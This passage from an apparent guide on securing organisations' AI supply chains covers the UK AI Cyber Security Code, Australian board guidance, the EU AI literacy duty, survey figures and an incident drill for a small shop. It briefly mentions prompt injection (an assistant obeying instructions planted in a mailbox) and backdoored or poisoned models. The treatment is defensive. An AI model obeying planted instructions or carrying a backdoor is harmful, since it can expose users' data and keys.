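The UK government's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice sets out thirteen principles that cover the whole life of an AI system. ETSI, a European standards body, used it as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, published in April 2025. The government's companion guide, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written by the security architect Sotiropoulos, includes examples close to the insurer's. In one, an organisation builds a chatbot on a provider's API. In another, a medium-sized company further trains an open model to detect fraud.

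The Code is a better guide than the eight-country document for an organisation that wants to know how to run its own system from design to retirement. A supplier's claim to follow the Code is not proof that it does, because the companion guide leaves verification to standards bodies and certifiers.

The Coalition for Secure AI separates organisations that make models from those that build them into products. The insurer does both, since it fine-tunes its classifier. The coalition advises makers to keep a signed-off inventory of every data source and each change made to it, which is more exact than the eight agencies' advice. It also advises them to record the calls that a model's software normally makes, so that staff notice new ones. The classifier's software does not need to contact the internet, so any attempt should raise an alarm.

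The report by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre is most useful for finding parts that an assessment has missed. It lists 11 "grey zones" where nobody clearly has control, including outside data labelling and AI tools that staff use without permission. For example, the insurer's table would not cover a claims handler who pastes medical reports into a free chatbot. The report also recommends AIBOMs as a defence against backdoors. Such a list helps staff find every system that uses a dataset known to be poisoned, but it does little to help them discover the poisoning.

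### When a large provider will not answer

The main criticism of the eight-country guidance is that a small buyer cannot get answers to its questions. An insurer that spends £2,000 a month has no power over a company with millions of customers, and may receive only a link to a standard page in reply to a long questionnaire. Larger customers also have this problem. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the largest model makers treat the origin of their training data as a trade secret, so this information is often unavailable for the most widely used models. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre also list difficulty obtaining assurance among the problems organisations face. The agencies say their guidance is for large organisations, infrastructure operators and governments, which suggests that they did not write it mainly for the smallest buyers.

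Much of the work doesn't depend on the provider. The insurer can check its own cloud settings, the classifier and its data, and the gateway, which most needs checking. For the closed model, it can collect the published terms, test results and retirement dates in an afternoon, then run its own tests. It would still not know where the model's training data came from or who inside the provider can read the insurer's claims.

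Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers who can't get details ask for less. A company worried about European privacy law could ask for a signed statement or an outside assessment that the training data meets its requirements, without asking for the data's sources. A large provider may already have such a statement and could share it without extra work. They also hope that listing missing facts openly, together with requirements from governments and big customers, will push suppliers to disclose more. That won't help the insurer this year, but it is plausible, because the US Congress has used purchasing rules in a similar way, passing a law that will require government contractors to certify that they do not use certain Chinese companies' chips.

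The most practical response is for the insurer to limit its use of the system where questions remain unanswered. It doesn't know which subcontractors receive the claims text, so it keeps injury claims out of the system and accepts the risk for burst-pipe claims. If handlers also need help with injury claims, the insurer could run an open-weight model for those claims on its rented servers. It would then have to answer most of the guidance's questions about that model itself, and its staff may find some as hard to answer as the provider did.

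## What boards and staff need to know

When the provider of an important system won't answer a question, the board should decide whether to use the service anyway. On 5 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency that runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published guidance for boards, written with the Australian Institute of Company Directors, a professional body. Most of it covers criminals who use AI to attack, but part covers the AI that an organisation buys.

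### Four actions for a board

The agency asks boards to take four actions:

- Review how advances in the most capable AI models could affect the organisation's security, including new kinds of attack.
- Assess the risk of relying on AI providers, including supply chain risks and foreign ownership, control and influence.
- Make sure that the organisation can prevent, detect, respond to and recover from attacks that AI agents help to carry out.
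- Improve the governance, processes and skills with which the organisation manages its own use of AI.

The first and third actions are mainly about speed. The agency expects AI to cut the time attackers need to find and exploit a flaw from days to hours, and warns that a model can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. A board that accepted a small weakness two years ago because exploiting it took rare skill may need to reconsider.

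Directors cannot check most of this themselves, so they depend on management for evidence. One of the agency's questions is whether the organisation has updated and tested its incident plans. An answer such as "we tested the plan in March, it took nine hours, and two people had the wrong telephone number" is more useful than "yes" because the board can act on it.

In *ASD and AICD publish guidance on Frontier AI cyber threats* (2026), the Australian Institute of Company Directors accepts that small companies and charities may not manage every step, and advises their boards to consider their own circumstances, including how much they rely on other companies' software. The second action probably matters most for the furniture shop, whose directors may be two people who also serve customers.

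### Why foreign control counts as a cyber risk

According to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*, boards should treat foreign control of a provider as a cyber risk "in its own right". ASD's own wording is a little weaker, because it lists foreign control as one part of supply chain risk. ASD also gives no reason for the advice. iTnews notes that the guidance followed the US order of June 2026, after which Anthropic switched off its two newest models, but the timing does not prove a connection.

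Security specialists try to keep information private, keep it correct and keep systems running (confidentiality, integrity and availability). A government with power over an AI provider can affect all three. It can demand customers' data, press a developer to change what a model will say, or order the company to stop serving some people. Losing an AI assistant for 18 days causes an organisation the same problem whether a criminal or a government is responsible.

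In its advice on the AI supply chain, the Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that control and influence can affect a model's performance or bias, and may change over time. If a board had checked who owned Cursor in July 2026, its answer would have been out of date by the end of August. The check therefore needs repeating, at least when a contract comes up for renewal or a supplier announces a sale.

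The advice is hard for Australian boards to follow, because ruling out foreign providers would rule out nearly all the best models. According to iTnews, nearly all the leading developers are headquartered in the United States, China is the only other country with several competitive ones, and France's Mistral is one of the few credible alternatives. Choosing a domestic provider does not remove the risk, since American companies also lost access to Anthropic's models in June.

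Switching suppliers in a hurry can also weaken security. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes European public bodies, including the city of Copenhagen, that have begun moving to regionally managed cloud services. It also warns that organisations often set up alternative suppliers faster than they can check their security. A local supplier with a weak login system could expose more data than a foreign supplier with a strong one.

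The Institute of Company Directors advises boards to test management's choice of vendor and ask about any "strategic and sovereign risks". A board can ask what the organisation would lose if a government intervened, how long it could work without the service, and what an alternative would cost. It can then accept foreign control of a tool that drafts adverts but not of one that reads patients' records.

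### What each role should be able to answer and do

The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to educate everyone who develops, deploys, uses or maintains AI, but leaves them to decide what each group needs to know. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Role | Should be able to answer | Should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Board | What would stop if our main AI provider cut us off, and who accepted that risk? | Ask for the result of the last test, and limit what AI may do without a person |
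| Buyer | Which model does this product use, who runs it, and who else receives our data? | Restrict or refuse a product when the answers are missing |
| Security team | Which systems use this component, and which keys could it read? | Cancel those keys and confirm that the old ones no longer work |
| Developer | What could this system reach if the model obeyed a stranger? | Pin versions, keep keys out of the code and remove tools the system doesn't need |
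| Ordinary user | Which AI tools may I use, and with what information? | Check an answer against its source and report anything odd to a named person |

In a small business, one person may have three of these roles. In a larger one, the people in these roles need to meet, especially the buyer and the security team. The Forum found that 76% of organisations that rate their own resilience as high involve security staff in purchasing, compared with 53% of those that rate it as insufficient.

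Staff can memorise a table like this without understanding it. Someone who has learnt "keep our data in this country" or "always have a backup" will give the right answer until a detail changes. A better test of understanding describes a situation where the slogan leads to the wrong answer.

Moving an organisation's data to a data centre in its own country does not end foreign control if the provider is American. Local law then applies as well, but the US government can still demand data from the provider or order it to stop the service.

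An organisation that buys AI tools from two vendors may not be able to use one if the other fails. Both products may use the same model, or different models on the same cloud, so the buyer has to ask each vendor which model and cloud it uses. The buyer also needs to know whether the second tool can do the first one's job.

An incident is not over when the security team has removed a malicious package from every server, because the attacker may still have every key that those servers could read and may have created new accounts.

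If an assistant ignored planted instructions in all 100 tests, its developer still shouldn't let it search the whole mailbox, because 100 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. The developer should ask what the assistant could do when it does obey a planted instruction, and give it only the access for which that result is tolerable.

A manager could ask an ordinary user, "You connected a note-taking assistant to your work email, then deleted the app from your phone. Can the company behind it still read your email?" It probably can, until someone cancels the permission in the email account. To check that the employee hasn't memorised the answer, the manager can change the story so that she only uploaded one document. The company then has no continuing access to her email, but it may have kept the document.

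### The EU's duty of AI literacy

In the European Union, some education of this kind is a legal duty. The AI Act applies it to "providers", the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to "deployers", the organisations that use them, such as an insurer or a shop with an AI assistant. The original Article 4, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025), required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operated AI systems for them.

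The duty applied from 2 February 2025, but supervision and enforcement were due to begin only on 3 August 2026, according to the Irish law firm Beauchamps. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, changed the duty a week before that date. It took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. Organisations were therefore subject to the original, stricter wording for almost 18 months, apparently with no authority able to enforce it.

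Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the European Commission proposed going further, by removing the direct duty on organisations and asking governments to encourage AI literacy instead. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026.

The compromise keeps a weaker duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what staff already know and how they will use the AI. Under the new article, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, no organisation has to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives cost as the main reason. It states that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and would burden smaller ones in particular, but cites no evidence on whether the training had worked.

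Neither version of Article 4 mentions security. However, the Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of AI's risks and the harm it can cause, which surely covers the theft of a customer database. In May 2025 the Commission published advice on the original duty. According to the National Law Review's summary, organisations should make sure that staff know what AI is, how it works, which AI the organisation uses, and what its opportunities and dangers are. Those dangers could include prompt injection and leaked keys.

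An organisation could probably meet the duty without covering either, because the law does not list the topics and a course on bias and invented facts would support the development of AI literacy. Security staff can use the duty to get time and money for training, but compliance is weak evidence that anyone could handle an incident.

The Commission's advice on how to build AI literacy is still useful. In its *AI literacy questions and answers*, it warned that just telling staff to read an AI system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. The Commission wrote this about the earlier, stricter wording, so it is less clear what an organisation now risks by doing only that. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance, which may settle the question.

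### What surveys show about practice

Surveys published in 2026 differ widely on how many organisations check their AI. The most representative is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned with the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities.

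Among UK businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools and another 10% were adopting or considering them. Only 24% of these two groups combined had any security practices for AI, or about 7% of all UK businesses. Some of the others had a fair reason not to, because they hadn't started using AI. But even if every business with such practices were already using AI, only about 35% of AI users would have them.

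Another 45% said that AI was not relevant to their organisation. Some of them may be mistaken, because a vendor can add AI to a helpdesk or accounting program without the customer choosing it.

Supplier checks were also rare. Ipsos found that 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% had looked at their wider supply chain. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the figures were 48% and 24%. When Ipsos asked how much security mattered in choosing software, 38% of all businesses said it was not a major concern because they bought from established companies. Salesloft, Mixpanel and Microsoft were all established companies when their customers' data leaked or was left exposed.

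More encouragingly, the World Economic Forum reports that 64% of organisations assess the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. The total includes 40% that repeat the review and 24% that do it once. The Forum produced the study with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. The sample was 804 executives, academics, and leaders from civil society and the public sector in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*.

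A third survey, based on workshops by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests a possible explanation.

| | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | World Economic Forum | Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | A random sample of UK businesses and charities | 804 leaders in 92 countries | 18 workshop participants from 13 organisations |
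| Who was behind it | The UK government | The Forum, with Accenture | An innovation company and an Oxford University centre |
| Checks on AI | 24% of businesses using or considering AI have security practices for it | 64% assess AI tools before use | 78% have limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain |
| Checks on suppliers | 15% of businesses review immediate suppliers | 74% of the most resilient organisations, 48% of the least | 28% have changed vendors over trust or compliance |

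The gap between 24% and 64% is too wide to be due to chance. Most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees, while the Forum's respondents include security leaders from companies with more than 100,000. The questions also differed, and "practices to manage the risks" may sound more demanding than "a process to assess the tool". Large UK businesses review their suppliers at about the same rate as the Forum's least resilient group. For the furniture shop, the UK survey is the better guide to what similar businesses do.

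The surveys also show different trends. The Forum's figure for AI checks nearly doubled in a year. Ipsos asked about AI for the first time, so it has no earlier figure to compare, but the share of UK businesses that review their suppliers has hardly changed since 2020. However, the share of large UK businesses that require suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year, though a certificate would not have prevented the theft of Drift's tokens.

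All these figures describe what people say their organisation does. The 78% from the workshop suggests a further problem, because an organisation that sees only part of its supply chain can truthfully report that it assesses its AI when it assesses only that part.

### Whether training changes what people do

There is little evidence that AI security training changes behaviour. The UK survey counts training sessions and doesn't follow the staff who attended. It found that 19% of all businesses and 84% of large ones had held cyber security training in the past year. Of the businesses that had a breach, 31% made changes to staff or training afterwards, the most common step taken to prevent another.

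The same data cannot show whether the training worked. Large businesses do the most training and also report the most breaches (69%, compared with 42% of businesses with fewer than ten staff). Training is unlikely to be the cause, because large companies have more people to target and better tools for noticing an attack. Those differences would hide any benefit from the training.

An organisation could get better evidence by testing its own staff. Suppose a company trains 100 of its 200 employees, then a month later sends all 200 a harmless request to connect an unapproved AI tool to their work accounts. Twenty of the untrained staff accept and 12 of the trained staff do. This is only weak evidence that the training worked, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one trial in eight with groups this small. The same rates with 400 people in each group would be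 convincing. The company could repeat the test with different requests over a year before drawing a conclusion, and train the other half in the meantime if the early results look good.

### A drill that measures competence

A drill is a more direct measure because it tests whether the organisation can do what an incident would require. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular exercises, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wants each organisation to have an incident plan for its AI supply chain. Neither describes a particular exercise. The following drill takes about an hour.

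1. One person chooses a component, such as the gateway, and decides what has happened to it. She doesn't warn anyone and takes no further part until the end.
2. She tells the people who would respond, and starts a clock.
3. They write three lists: the systems that use the component, the keys to replace and the work that would stop. They note the time when they finish each list.
4. She checks the lists against sources that the team did not use, such as installed packages, the gateway's logs, the connected applications in the email system and recent invoices.

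For the furniture shop, correct answers might look like this.

| Component and event | Systems that use it | Keys to replace | Work that would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, malicious version installed | Chat assistant; a script that translates product descriptions | Both AI providers' keys, master key, database password, cloud credentials, keys issued to the shop's applications | Chat replies and translations |
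| Language model, withdrawn by its provider | The same two | None | The same, until staff switch models |
| Chat window, break-in at the company that makes it | Website; customer contacts | The token for customer contacts, and any key the shop gave the company | Chat on the website |
| Open-weight complaints model, backdoor reported | Complaints system; monthly report | None, if the file holds only numbers | Sorting complaints, and the report |

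People who have learnt to replace keys after every incident tend to get the second and fourth rows wrong. When a provider withdraws a model, nobody has stolen anything, so an hour spent replacing keys only leaves customers without replies for another hour.

Suppose the shop's staff draw the first row. They list the chat assistant after five minutes and four of the six kinds of key after 40 minutes. They miss the translation script, which a colleague wrote last year, and forget the database password and the cloud credentials because the gateway's settings page doesn't show them. In a real theft, the cloud credentials would be among the most dangerous to leave unchanged. The score should therefore put omissions before speed, or staff will learn to finish quickly with a short list.

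The Australian documents set no target time, but an hour is a reasonable goal for a small organisation. In the break-ins at AI hosting platforms in autumn 2026, thieves tested two stolen keys within 30 minutes. A team that needs a day to list its keys will probably be too late to prevent the first use, though it could still stop the much heavier use that came days later. Only 29% of UK businesses have a list of their critical assets and 25% have a formal incident plan, so many would start far from the one-hour goal.

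Later drills can be harder. The organiser can leave out the one person who knows where everything is, or start the drill on a Friday evening, which is when news of the June shutdown reached Britain. She can also include a supplier, for example by asking the chat company which of the shop's tokens it holds and timing the reply. The Forum found that 44% of the organisations that rate themselves most resilient rehearse incidents with partners, compared with 16% of the least resilient.

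A team with a well-kept spreadsheet could do well in the drill without understanding what it lists, so the organiser should finish by asking which key the team would cancel first and why. The check in the fourth step can also miss a tool that leaves no trace in the company's records, such as a free chatbot on someone's own phone. Times may improve from one drill to the next because staff remember the last answer, so each drill should use a component that earlier drills didn't cover.
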